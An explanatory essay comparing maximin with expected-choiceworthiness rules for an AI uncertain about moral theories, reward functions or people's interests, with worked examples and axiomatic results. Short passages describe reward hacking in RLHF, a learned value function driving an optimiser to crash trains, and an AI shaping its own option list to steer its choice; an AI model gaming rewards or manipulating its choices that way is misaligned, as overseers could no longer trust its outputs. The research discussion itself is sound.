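# Should an AI that is unsure of human values maximise the worst case?

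## What does it mean to maximise the worst case over human values?

Maximin is a rule for making decisions under uncertainty that selects the option whose worst possible result is best. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it in the 1930s and 1940s, and its textbook uses concern uncertain facts, such as whether it will rain. A walker who follows maximin and dislikes getting soaked more than carrying an umbrella will always take the umbrella, because the worst walk with it is better than the worst walk without it.

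An agent can also know all the facts and still not know what to do. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a government that knows exactly what a carbon tax would do. The tax would make people alive now poorer and reduce how much people in the future suffer from climate change. Better forecasts would not help the government decide how to weigh one group against the other. An AI system that acts for people faces this difficulty and others. It may not know what those people want, and the function its developers trained to represent their wishes may be wrong. Maximin extends to such cases if the worst case is taken over accounts of what is good, rather than over states of the world such as sunshine and rain.

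### The rule and its main rival

An agent must choose one option from a list. It has several value models, each of which is a candidate account of what is good or wanted and gives every option a score. A value model can be a moral theory, one person's preferences, or a reward function that a machine has learned. The value models that the agent takes seriously make up its candidate set. Its credence in a value model is its degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the model is the right one. When the value model is a moral theory, the score is called choiceworthiness, which MacAskill and colleagues define as the strength of the reasons for choosing the option.

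Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, supply a convenient notation. A is the set of options and T the candidate set; t(a) is the score that value model t gives to option a; c(t) is the credence in t, and the credences add up to 1. Maximin then chooses

$$\arg\max_{a \in A}\; \min_{t \in T}\; t(a)$$

In words: for each option, find the lowest score that any value model in the candidate set gives it, and choose the option for which that lowest score is highest. The main rival to maximin maximises expected choiceworthiness:

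$$\arg\max_{a \in A}\; \sum_{t \in T} c(t)\,t(a)$$

For each option, the agent multiplies each theory's score by the credence in that theory and adds up the products, then chooses the option with the largest sum. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning with moral theories in place of states of the world. MacAskill and colleagues defend it as the default whenever the agent has definite credences and can compare scores across theories.

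Suppose a city asks an AI to choose between three health programmes, A, B and C. The AI has credence 0.60 in a moral theory that counts only the total benefit, 0.39 in one that gives priority to the worst off, and 0.01 in one that judges a programme by whether the people affected consent to it.

| Programme | Total benefit (0.60) | Priority to the worst off (0.39) | Consent (0.01) | Lowest score | Expected choiceworthiness |
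|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 77.5 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 49.8 |
| C | 40 | 35 | 32 | 32 | 38.0 |

Maximin picks C, whose lowest score is 32. Maximising expected choiceworthiness picks A, whose expected score is 0.60 × 90 + 0.39 × 60 + 0.01 × 10 = 77.5, about twice C's. The two rules rank the programmes in opposite orders.

Much of the gap arises because maximin ignores the AI's credences, while expected choiceworthiness weights each theory by them. Under maximin, the AI could become almost certain of the total-benefit theory and still choose C, as long as the consent theory stayed in the candidate set. Under expected choiceworthiness, if the AI's credence in the consent theory rose and the other two theories kept their relative shares, A would rank highest until that credence reached about 0.58, B from there to about 0.86, and C above that.

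Maximin does depend heavily on which value models are in the candidate set. Without the consent theory, the lowest scores are 60 for A, 50 for B and 35 for C, so maximin also picks A. An agent that follows maximin therefore still has to judge plausibility, but only once, when it decides which value models to take seriously. After that, every model in the set has the same power to determine an option's lowest score.

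The example assumes that a 10 from the consent theory and a 60 from the priority theory are on the same scale, which philosophers dispute. It also leaves out minimax regret, a rule similar to maximin that compares shortfalls from the best available score instead of the scores themselves.

### Theories, people and reward functions

The formula does not specify what the members of T are. In the example they are rival moral theories, of which at most one is right, and the AI does not know which. Ecoffet and Lehman built learning agents for this situation in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Their agents have fixed credences across several choiceworthiness functions and must find a compromise between them, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner maximises a single reward.

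The columns of the table could instead stand for three groups of residents, making up 60, 39 and 1 per cent of the city's population, with each score recording how well a group fares under a programme. The numbers stay the same, so each rule gives the same result. But under programme A, one resident in a hundred now actually ends up at 10, whereas before, that score would have mattered only if an improbable theory turned out to be true.

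In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) describes two choices with the same numbers. One person considers leaving a dull job for a start-up, with a 20 per cent chance of an outcome worth 1, a 50 per cent chance of 4, a 29 per cent chance of 6 and a 1 per cent chance of 7. A government considers a policy that would put those same percentages of the population at those same levels. The average is 4.01 and the minimum is 1 in both cases, so averaging treats the gamble and the distribution alike, and so does maximin. Compared with a safe alternative worth 4 (the current job, or a policy that gives everyone 4), the start-up and the unequal policy are both narrowly better under averaging and worse under maximin.

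The members of T can also be reward functions that fit the same evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, but many different rewards would explain the same behaviour. A cautious agent can plan for the worst reward function that the evidence allows, but it needs to confine the candidates to a bounded set. An appendix to *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows why, using an expert who always takes one particular action. Without a bound, for any policy the agent might adopt, some reward function compatible with the expert's behaviour makes the worst-case objective diverge. Every policy then counts as a solution, so the rule gives no guidance.

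The same problem arises in training language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that score well on a reward model, a learned function that stands in for human judgment. The reward model contains errors, and training tends to favour answers that score well because of them. Researchers call this reward hacking. One defence is to estimate the reward several times and use only the lowest estimate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) does this for a method that trains directly on people's choices between answers. It treats each model in an ensemble as an independent estimate of one true reward and takes the minimum.

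With a single unknown quantity to estimate, the choice between averaging and the worst case becomes a matter of degree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both from one formula for a cautious "effective reward":

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

Here r is the uncertain reward, the expectation runs over its possible values, and β is a positive number that, in this kind of training, controls how closely the model must stay to its starting behaviour. The result approaches the plain average as β grows and the lowest value of r as β shrinks towards zero. The health programmes show this effect if their scores are treated as three estimates of a single reward, with the credences as probabilities. At β = 10, programme A still leads, with 53.6 against 49.4 for B. At β = 5, B leads with 47.9. At β =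 1, C is just ahead of B, 35.5 to 34.6. An engineer who finds maximin too cautious and averaging not cautious enough can choose an intermediate β.

### Which kind of disagreement is it?

An agent that is uncertain about theories or reward functions is looking for a right answer, and maximising the worst case is a way of handling the risk of missing it. When residents have different interests, each has a real claim and there is no right resident to find, so taking the minimum is a proposal about how to share among them.

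Moral disagreement between people complicates this, because the people who hold the moral theories are also affected by the decision. In *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, Robinson (2023) explains why moral disagreement is harder to handle than disagreement about facts or preferences. She imagines an "AI Decider", an all-purpose system whose decisions affect people in morally significant ways, and considers how it should handle three disagreements. Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. There is a fact about this, so the system should treat their opinions as evidence, perhaps assign a probability of 0.5, and act on that. Carla wants to go skiing on holiday and Dan wants to go snorkelling. There is no fact about which is better, so the system should look for a fair compromise. Emma thinks that she and Fred have a duty to give their holiday money to charity,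 and Fred thinks that they do not. Both would like the holiday, but only if taking it were permissible, so their preferences do not clash, yet their disagreement does not look much like the factual one about the cinema either.

Robinson distinguishes three responses to a disagreement like Emma and Fred's. A moral solution applies some theory or principle and largely ignores what each person believes. A compromise solution takes the conflicting views as inputs to a fair procedure, such as a vote. An epistemic solution treats the views as evidence about what is morally true, sets credences accordingly, and then applies a rule for acting under uncertainty. Robinson finds moral solutions the weakest, because picking a theory is arbitrary when the dispute is about which theory is right, and a search for shared principles works only as far as people agree. She finds neither compromise nor epistemic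 solutions better in general.

Maximin can be a moral solution, a compromise or an epistemic solution, which is a large part of why arguments about it go wrong. A designer who builds it in because they believe justice requires helping the worst-off person first has adopted a moral solution. Taking the minimum over the residents' own conflicting ratings is a compromise. As an epistemic solution, maximin replaces the usual rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In Robinson's example, with credence split evenly over whether Emma and Fred have a duty to donate, the usual rule may favour donating, because breaking a real duty would be very bad and giving without a duty only mildly bad. Maximin would favour donating at any credence in the duty above zero, provided that the view stayed in the candidate set.

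Some recent work on AI conflates two of these roles, measuring how many people endorse a theory and expressing confidence that it is correct. Szabo and colleagues define credence as the extent to which a society advocates a theory. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, likewise treat credences as a proxy for the share of people who endorse a theory, and add in a footnote that credences may also express one individual's confidence. These quantities can differ in either direction. For example, the evidence may make the consent theory more likely than not to be correct even if only one resident in a hundred holds it. Robinson makes a similar point about voting: if finding the correct moral theory is like finding the correct theory of physics, a poll will produce a "folk morality" as unreliable as folk physics.

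There is a case for treating uncertainty about values and disagreement over them together. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that persistent disagreement about norms makes it rational to be uncertain about them, so the spread of opinion should affect an AI's credences. The paper also raises the concern that an AI's built-in norms could let some people illegitimately coerce others, which remains a concern even if the norms are correct. The same disagreement can therefore give the AI both a reason for doubt and a duty to be fair to the people who disagree.

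The facts of a dispute also don't determine which response to use. Robinson gives the example of a rule requiring seatbelts, which some citizens think is morally required because it saves lives and others find repugnant because it limits freedom. An AI could be quite unsure who is right but still be sure that a vote is the right way to settle the matter. If people also disagree about voting, the designers face the same choice about how to handle that disagreement, and they have to start somewhere. Robinson advises starting where the moral risk is smallest, taking into account both the chance of a moral mistake and how much would be lost by making it.

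This is sensible advice, but it does not decide between maximin and averaging, because it leaves open how to measure the risk. Robinson's example of a massive moral risk is destroying the world in the belief that this would be either the best or the worst thing one could do. If the stakes are symmetrical and the credences even, expected choiceworthiness ranks that act level with a neutral one, while maximin ranks it lower. Robinson's verdict sounds closer to maximin here, though she does not adopt the rule. She also assumes that there are moral facts, and allows that without them compromise solutions may be the only ones that make sense. Maximin over moral theories would then lose its rationale as insurance against error.

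### Why a good argument in one case can fail in another

MacAskill and colleagues mention the argument from ignorance in passing: one might favour expected value when one has definite probabilities, and maximin when one has no clue what probabilities to assign. If the argument is good, it applies to an AI that cannot set credences over moral theories, or over reward functions that fit its data equally well. It does not support maximin among residents, because the city knows how many residents there are and how each of them would fare. It also does not support choosing programme C in the original example, because the AI there has credences and maximin ignores them.

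Arguments from fairness, by contrast, support taking the minimum over people rather than over moral theories. A person at 10 can ask why she should accept so little so that others may have 90, and "because it raises the average" is a poor reply to someone who gets none of the increase. A moral theory has no life that can go badly, so if the consent theory is false, choosing programme A wrongs nobody by ignoring it. The people who believe the theory might still have a grievance, but that grievance rests on their own claims, so the minimum should be taken over those people.

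Buchak distinguishes personal gambles from social policies by who gains and who loses. Someone who gambles on a start-up stands to gain or lose herself, and she may take that chance if she likes. A policy moves benefits from some people to others, and those who lose have not chosen it. People's judgments seem to reflect this distinction. Buchak cites a study of health priorities by Erik Nord in which participants counted the interests of the worst off about five times as heavily as those of the best off, while most were far less cautious about risks to themselves. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the experimenters interpreted the answers about risk by assuming that people maximise expected utility. Even so, the gap suggests that someone can reject maximin for her own gambles and lean towards it for society without contradicting herself.

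John Rawls, the philosopher most closely associated with maximin as a principle of justice, distinguished it from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called them "two very different things" and set out to defend the first without relying on the second. An AI designer who cites Rawls to support worst-case planning over uncertain reward functions is therefore relying on an argument about fair distribution rather than choice under uncertainty.

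The case for taking the lowest of several learned rewards is narrower still, because it depends on the reward models making errors. If training exploits those errors, a bad answer is less likely to score well with every model in an ensemble, at least as long as the models do not all make the same mistake. A resident's low score, by contrast, may accurately reflect that the programme is bad for her, which is a reason to attend to it whether or not an optimiser has exploited errors in the measurements.

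In practice an AI will often face several of these problems at once. The city's system may be unsure what each group of residents wants but quite sure that the groups want different things. It could average over its guesses about each group's wishes, then choose the option that is best for whichever group it serves worst. The first step deals with risk and the second with fairness, so someone who thinks maximin is far too timid a response to uncertainty could consistently accept the second.

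## Why would an agent look only at the worst case?

An agent has good reason to look only at the worst case when it faces an opponent who moves second and gains whatever the agent loses. The opponent will pick the reply that hurts the agent most, so the agent's best move is the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Wald extended this rule, called maximin, to decisions with no opponent by treating the unknown state of the world as the second player. But the state of the world, including which moral theory is true, isn't chosen to harm the agent, so maximin needs another justification in these decisions. The usual one is that the agent has no probabilities to work with.

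### What follows from having no probabilities

Suppose that the city's AI has the table of scores for programmes A, B and C but no credences in the three theories. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied choices like this by listing conditions that a decision rule might meet and working out which rules meet them. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, restate seven of Milnor's conditions. With theories in place of states of the world, they are:

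- Ordering: the agent can rank all the options, and the ranking is transitive.
- Symmetry: it makes no difference which theory gives which score.
- Dominance: an option that every theory scores higher than another is better.
- Independence of other options: adding an option to the list does not change the ranking of the rest.
- Duplication: listing the same theory twice changes nothing.
- Convexity: if the agent is indifferent between two options, a coin toss between them is at least as good as either.
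- Continuity: a ranking that holds in a series of ever closer cases also holds in the case they approach.

Maximin is the only rule that meets all seven conditions. The first step of the proof shows that only an option's highest and lowest scores matter. The economist Leonid Hurwicz found this result in 1951 and later published a tidier version with Kenneth Arrow, and *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a short proof. Suppose one option scores 10 on the first theory and 90 on the other two, written (10, 90, 90), and another scores (90, 10, 10). Each option scores the same on the second theory as on the third, so by duplication the AI can merge those two theories. That leaves (10, 90) and (90, 10), which are equally good by symmetry. So (10, 90, 90) is exactly as good as (90, 10, 10), and by symmetry as good as (10, 10, 90). An option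 that scores 10, 90 and anything in between must rank between (10, 10, 90) and (10, 90, 90). Since those two are equally good, the middle score makes no difference.

Convexity then makes the highest score irrelevant. (10, 10, 90) and (10, 90, 10) are equally good by symmetry. A coin toss between them has expected scores of (10, 50, 50), and convexity makes the toss at least as good as either. The highest score has therefore fallen from 90 to 50 without making the option worse. Repeating the step lowers it to 30, then 20, and so on towards 10, and continuity extends the result to 10 itself.

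Each of maximin's rivals violates at least one of the seven conditions. Maskin's *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) collects the main theorems and adds some new ones. The table also uses a condition Maskin calls column linearity, which requires that the choice stay the same when the same bonus is added to every option under one theory.

| Rule | What it looks at | Choice in the example | Condition it breaks |
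|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Lowest score | C | Column linearity |
| Hurwicz's rule | Weighted average of highest and lowest scores | Depends on the weight | Convexity, column linearity |
| Laplace's rule | Plain average of all scores | A | Duplication |
| Minimax regret | Largest shortfall from the best available score | A | Independence of other options |

Under Hurwicz's rule, the agent chooses C if the weight on the highest score is below one sixth, B if it is between one sixth and one third, and A if it is above one third.

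The strongest argument for maximin over Laplace's rule is that Laplace's rule depends on how moral theories are counted, and nobody knows how to count them. With three theories at equal weight, A averages 53.3, B 43.3 and C 35.7. If a philosopher splits the consent theory into three versions that agree about every programme, B overtakes A, by 38 to 36. With thirteen versions, C comes first. The ranking changes even though nobody has learned anything new about morality. Maximin's ranking stays the same, because the extra versions don't change any programme's worst score.

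That immunity conflicts with strong Pareto, though. Gustafsson (2022) proves in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* that no rule can combine duplication, symmetry, transitivity and independence of other options with strong Pareto. In the proof above, (10, 90, 90) and (10, 10, 90) come out level, even though the first is better on one theory and worse on none. Gustafsson would keep strong Pareto and conclude that every plausible rule depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Leximin, for example, satisfies strong Pareto but violates duplication. The usual objection to Laplace's rule, that it depends on this division, would therefore count against every plausible rule.

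Maximin looks weakest on column linearity. Adding 25 to every programme's score on the consent theory switches maximin's choice from C to B, and adding 50 switches it to A. Neither addition changes the differences between the programmes' scores on that theory, so the choice depends on where the theory's zero lies, which is hard to settle for a moral theory.

Convexity is also open to doubt, since an agent willing to give some weight to the best case has no reason to accept it. Maskin shows that maximin can be derived without it. Suppose the AI can tell which of two scores is higher but not by how much, and that at least once it turns down an option with a higher best score for one with a lower best score. Given the remaining conditions, one such choice commits it to maximin in every case. This supports maximin for an AI that can compare levels across theories but not the sizes of gains, but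 the argument doesn't apply to an AI that can compare both.

The axiomatic case has a gap that matters more for theories than for weather. Symmetry swaps scores between theories, so it applies only to scores that more than one theory could give. Suppose the consent theory never scores anything above 33 and the other two never score anything below 34. Puppe and Schlag show that in such cases a rule can ignore the consent theory's scores and still satisfy all of Milnor's conditions. Such a rule would take the minimum over the other two theories and choose A. Puppe and Schlag recover maximin by requiring the ranges to overlap and adding another axiom, so the argument from ignorance applies only after someone has put the theories on a common scale on which their ranges overlap.

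### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. It needs no credences either, and it differs from maximin in measuring each option against the best that was available:

$$\arg\min_{a \in A}\; \max_{t \in T}\; \Big[\max_{b \in A} t(b) - t(a)\Big]$$

The best available scores in the health example are 90 for total benefit, 60 for priority and 32 for consent. Subtracting a programme's scores from these gives its regrets.

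| Programme | Total benefit | Priority to the worst off | Consent | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 2 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

Minimax regret picks A. All three programmes score badly on the consent theory, so choosing C gains at most 22 points on that theory, but it loses 50 on the total-benefit theory. The consent column determines maximin's choice because the scores there are low. Minimax regret depends instead on how much the choice can change the score in each column, so a theory that rates every option about equally badly has little influence. Adding the same bonus to every score in a column has no effect, because the bonus cancels in the subtraction. Minimax regret agrees with expected choiceworthiness here because of these particular numbers, not because of any general theorem.

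The drawback of minimax regret is that the agent's choice depends on options it rejects. Suppose a fourth programme, D, scores 20 for total benefit, 20 for priority and 75 for consent. D's largest regret is 70, so the agent rejects it. But D raises the best available consent score to 75, which raises A's largest regret to 65 and B's to 45, while C's stays at 50. The agent now chooses B under minimax regret, but would still choose C under maximin.

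This dependence is limited in Puppe and Schlag's version of the rule, where a new option can change the ranking of the others only if it beats all of them on at least one theory, as D does on consent. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, even treats such changes in ranking as the behavioural sign of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty without definite probabilities. Still, anyone who can add proposals to the list can influence what an AI following this rule chooses, and an AI that draws up its own list may influence its own choice through the options it includes.

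### When is the situation bad enough?

The axioms describe what an ignorant agent should do, but they leave open whether a given agent is that ignorant. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He thought maximin suited their choice, but insisted that it is "not, in general, a suitable guide" to choice under uncertainty. Following the economist William Fellner, Rawls named three features of a situation that make maximin plausible: the chooser has reason to distrust any probabilities, cares little for gains above what maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives.

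An AI has decent reasons to distrust its probabilities. There is no record of how often moral theories turn out to be true, and when several reward functions fit the data equally well, the probabilities it gives them come largely from its starting assumptions. Rawls adds that distrust is especially reasonable when the chooser must justify a fundamental decision to others, as a city's AI would have to. But the AI can't distrust its probabilities entirely, since it used some judgment of likelihood to draw up its candidate set. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people in Rawls's original position should assume they are equally likely to occupy any place in society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls later gave the missing probabilities only a minor role in his argument and relied on the other two features.

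It is harder to assume that an AI cares little about further gains, because many moral theories set no level of good that counts as enough. On the total-benefit theory, choosing C over A gives up more than half of the available good. Rawls saw the difficulty and gave a family of examples in which one option yields 0 or n and the other yields 1/n or 1. At n = 1,000, maximin gives up a possible 1,000 to avoid a possible loss of a thousandth, and Rawls agreed that for some n this is irrational. Part of his answer was that his principle of justice does not apply to such abstract possibilities. That answer doesn't work for a general-purpose AI, which may face almost any table of scores.

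The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends maximin in a version of this case where you need 1/n to stay alive, and so should take the option that guarantees it. This is right about money, because a small sum can make a vital difference. It does not help if the numbers measure choiceworthiness, because they would already include the value of staying alive. The encyclopedia's other point is more relevant here: Rawls's choosers decide only once and cannot recover from a mistake. An AI making an irreversible decision is in a similar position, unlike a city that reviews its health programmes every year.

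Whether the alternatives have intolerable outcomes depends partly on how much value remains when an AI is slightly wrong about what people want. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that learns a value function and, once that function passes a test of similarity to the human one, optimises the world for it. The paper calls the learned function catastrophic if expected human value always falls to the lowest level possible in that world as optimising power grows without limit.

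Cross and colleagues give an example with two trains and two switches. People give a score of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. A learned function could match the first three scores but give the crash 1. It is wrong about only one state in four, but a powerful optimiser that follows it will crash the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, only a test that allows no errors excludes every catastrophic function. In their continuous model, even a test that allows only tiny errors is not strict enough, because a function can match human values almost everywhere and still have a thin spike in score at the worst point.

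These proofs show that catastrophic functions exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues say that the spiked function is not particularly natural, and they expect most natural candidates that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Rawls's condition is about what could happen, so the proofs support it for an agent that optimises a single learned function without limit, but not for the choice between health programmes, unless a score of 10 on the consent theory stands for something people could not accept.

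Maximin does not automatically avoid the crash, either. Suppose the AI knows that its learned function may be wrong about any one of the four switch settings, and takes every function with at most one such error as a candidate. Each setting then gets 0 from some candidate, so all four have the same lowest score and maximin can't choose between them. If the only candidates are the learned function and the true one, the settings' lowest scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and maximin picks the setting with 0.9, which sends both trains straight. The rule helps when some candidate scores the dangerous setting correctly and the set is small enough that a safe setting still scores well under every candidate.

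Maximin does better with errors about trade-offs. Cross and colleagues also consider agents that value everything people value but weigh it differently, such as a restaurant's AI that sacrifices customer satisfaction to serve more meals. Let a and b be the amounts of two goods, and suppose people value 2a + b while the AI has learned a + 2b. If the feasible combinations fill a quarter-circle of radius 1, optimising the learned function yields a human value of 1.79, out of a possible 2.24. Maximin over the two functions chooses equal amounts of each good and yields 2.12. No outcome here is intolerable, so the benefit comes from compromise and does not depend on Rawls's condition.

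### A range of credences

An agent that lacks definite credences may still be able to narrow them to a range. The standard illustration uses two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because if the probability of red is below a half, the probability of black is above a half. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion.

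Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), represent it with a set of probability distributions. The agent works out an option's expected utility under each distribution in the set and judges the option by the lowest result. Applied to theories, with P as the set of credence distributions the agent regards as reasonable, the rule is

$$\arg\max_{a \in A}\; \min_{p \in P}\; \sum_{t \in T} p(t)\,t(a)$$

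The key axiom behind the worst-case rule weakens the usual independence condition of expected utility theory. When two options are each mixed in the same proportion with a third, their ranking must stay the same if the third has the same result in every state, but may change otherwise. This allows for hedging, since the third option may do well in the states where one of the first two does badly.

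This rule takes the minimum over the probability distributions in P, whereas maximin takes it over the theories themselves. The two rules agree if P contains every possible distribution, because the worst distribution for any option puts all its weight on the theory that scores that option lowest. If P contains only one distribution, the rule maximises expected choiceworthiness. In the health example, the AI might put the consent theory's probability somewhere between 0.01 and 0.30 and keep the ratio between the other two theories' probabilities unchanged. The lowest expected scores would then be 57.7 for A, 44.0 for B and 36.2 for C, so the AI would pick A, whereas maximin picks C.

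Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms and it is not indifferent between everything, exactly one closed, convex set fits them. It does not establish which set a designer should use. The theorem also assumes one utility function and uncertainty about facts, so applying it to moral theories again requires a common scale. The LessWrong forum post *minimax forecasting* stays closer to the original by using the rule for theoretical agents that are uncertain about their environment. It uses this rule instead of minimax regret largely because the mathematics is simpler.

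If an AI has even rough credences, using a set of distributions is easier to defend than maximin over theories, because the AI can be cautious without discarding what it knows. This caution may change very little. In the health example, the AI still picks A.

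## How can different theories be scored on one scale?

To apply maximin, the AI has to find the theory that rates each programme lowest. For programme A this is the consent theory, which gives it 10, while the priority theory gives it 60. But the first score measures how well A respects consent and the second how well it helps the worst off. Unless both theories use the same scale, 10 can't be called the lower score, and neither theory counts as the worst satisfied.

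Two kinds of claim can link the scales. A level comparison is a claim that one theory rates an option higher than another theory rates the same or a different option. A unit comparison is a claim about the relative size of gains or losses on different theories, for example that moving from A to B is twice as bad on the total-benefit theory as it is good on the consent theory. Maximin requires level comparisons and expected choiceworthiness requires unit comparisons. Neither kind can be derived from the other.

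### What each rule needs to know

Welfare economists worked this out for people. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, treated principles of social judgement as limits on information: a principle makes certain facts about welfare "inadmissible" if the verdict must stay the same whatever those facts are. D’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, expressed such limits as changes to the scores that must leave the ranking alone. With theories in place of people, two of them are:

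$$\text{levels only: } t(a) \to \varphi(t(a)) \qquad\qquad \text{units only: } t(a) \to \alpha_t + \beta\, t(a), \quad \beta > 0$$

An AI that can compare only levels may apply the same increasing function φ to every score, because this preserves the order of all the scores, which is the only information it has about them. An AI that can compare only units may add a different constant to each theory's scores and multiply all the scores by the same factor.

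Adding 50 to every score on the consent theory changes only the units, but it switches the maximin choice from C to A. Each programme's expected choiceworthiness rises by 0.5, so A still ranks first on expected choiceworthiness, by the same margin.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose A's consent score falls from 10 to −3,000. It was already the lowest of the nine scores, so their order does not change and maximin still picks C. A's expected choiceworthiness falls to 47.4, below B's 49.8, so maximising expected choiceworthiness now picks B instead of A.

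This split extends beyond the two rules. Suppose the ranking of two options depends only on their own scores, satisfies strong Pareto and treats all theories alike. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if the ranking must also stay the same under every units-only change, it must follow the plain sum of the scores. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) explains that weighted sums become possible without equal treatment. Expected choiceworthiness is one such sum, weighted by credence. With equal treatment, if the ranking must instead stay the same under every levels-only change, two mild extra conditions lead to leximin, which is maximin with ties broken by the second-lowest score, then the third-lowest, and so on. One condition is that a theory indifferent between all the options has no effect on the ranking. The other excludes the mirror-image rule that starts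 from the highest score.

If scores can't be compared across theories at all, any method that satisfies strong Pareto and ranks two options using only their own scores must be a dictatorship, in which one theory gets its way whenever it prefers one option to another. This is a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that allowing richer comparisons is the most promising way to escape it.

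Minimax regret also needs only unit comparisons, because adding a constant to all of a theory's scores doesn't change the regret. The theorem about sums doesn't apply to it, because its ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available.

An AI that can compare both levels and units can use either rule, but it still can't use just any blend of the two. The size of a point on the shared scale remains arbitrary, so doubling every score should not change the choice. With β at 10, an AI using the cautious "effective reward" of Hahami and colleagues picks A, but it picks B if every score doubles, because doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β. To set β, an engineer needs some outside standard for how much one point is worth.

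### Which comparison is easier between moral theories?

Level comparisons between people are often easy. Someone in constant pain is worse off than someone in comfortable health, even if nobody can say by how much. Moral theories have no welfare, so it is harder to see what would make it true that the consent theory rates A lower than the priority theory rates C.

Choiceworthiness measures reasons, and reasons usually favour one option over another, so differences in choiceworthiness are more basic than levels. Jennifer Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* surveys several ways to match differences across theories. Jacob Ross looks for two options whose difference in value is undisputed and uses that difference as the common unit. Christian Tarsney looks for a source of value that the theories share. For example, two theories may agree about the value of pleasure even though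 only one also values beauty. They then plausibly give the same score to an outcome that contains pleasure but no beauty, which fixes the levels as well as the units.

Theories with less in common are harder to match. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, consider halving average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population. Average utilitarianism implies that doing this is wrong, and total utilitarianism implies that not doing it is wrong. It is not obvious which mistake would be worse. If the two theories agree about the stakes in a world with one person, total utilitarianism decides almost every practical question about population, because its stakes grow with the number of people. If they agree about the stakes in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism decides almost all of these questions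 instead.

Even closely related theories can fail to determine a common scale. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) gives the example of someone who is sure that health care should give extra weight to the worse off but unsure how much. The versions of this view with different weights don't determine how to compare one version's scores with another's.

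Maximin has one source of level comparisons, which is the division most moral theories make between permissible and wrong acts. An act that one theory forbids naturally ranks below an act that another permits. But this gives only two levels, which doesn't help if every theory permits all three health programmes. Unit comparisons between moral theories are therefore more plausible than level comparisons. They need only an agreed difference, whereas the usual ways of making finer level comparisons also need an agreed starting point. This counts against maximin over theories, but not against maximin over residents.

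### Three ways to impose a scale

If the content of the theories doesn't settle the scale, a designer can impose one with a formula. The simplest sets a common zero. The zero point is the baseline, the outcome to which every value model gives a score of zero. With the status quo s as the baseline, the new scores are

$$t'(a) = t(a) - t(s)$$

Another formula runs every theory from 0 at its worst option to 1 at its best:

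$$t'(a) = \frac{t(a) - \min_b t(b)}{\max_b t(b) - \min_b t(b)}$$

The formula for equal variance uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each theory's scores:

$$t'(a) = \frac{t(a) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Suppose the city's present programme scores 30 for total benefit, 30 for priority and 20 for consent. The table gives each programme's lowest score under these formulas. A has the highest expected choiceworthiness in every row, partly because the AI has a credence of 0.99 in theories that favour it.

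| Scale | A's lowest score | B's lowest score | C's lowest score | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 10 | 30 | 32 | C |
| 50 added on consent | 60 | 50 | 35 | A |
| Zero at the status quo | −10 | 10 | 5 | B |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | B |
| Equal variance, means set to zero | −1.41 | −0.46 | −1.30 | B |
| Equal variance, means unchanged | 22.6 | 24.6 | 24.8 | C |

### Zero at the status quo

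With the status quo at zero, A scores below zero on the consent theory, while B and C score above zero on all three theories. Maximin therefore rejects A whatever units the theories use. The choice between B and C depends on the units, and tripling the scores on the total-benefit and priority theories switches the choice from B to C.

The zero must also mean something. D'Aspremont and Gevers prove that if the zero is arbitrary, so that the AI may move it for all the theories together, a common zero adds nothing without common units. For example, if the AI doubles one theory's scores, adds 10 to every theory's scores, and then halves the scores it doubled, that theory gains 5 points and the others gain 10, which changes how their levels compare.

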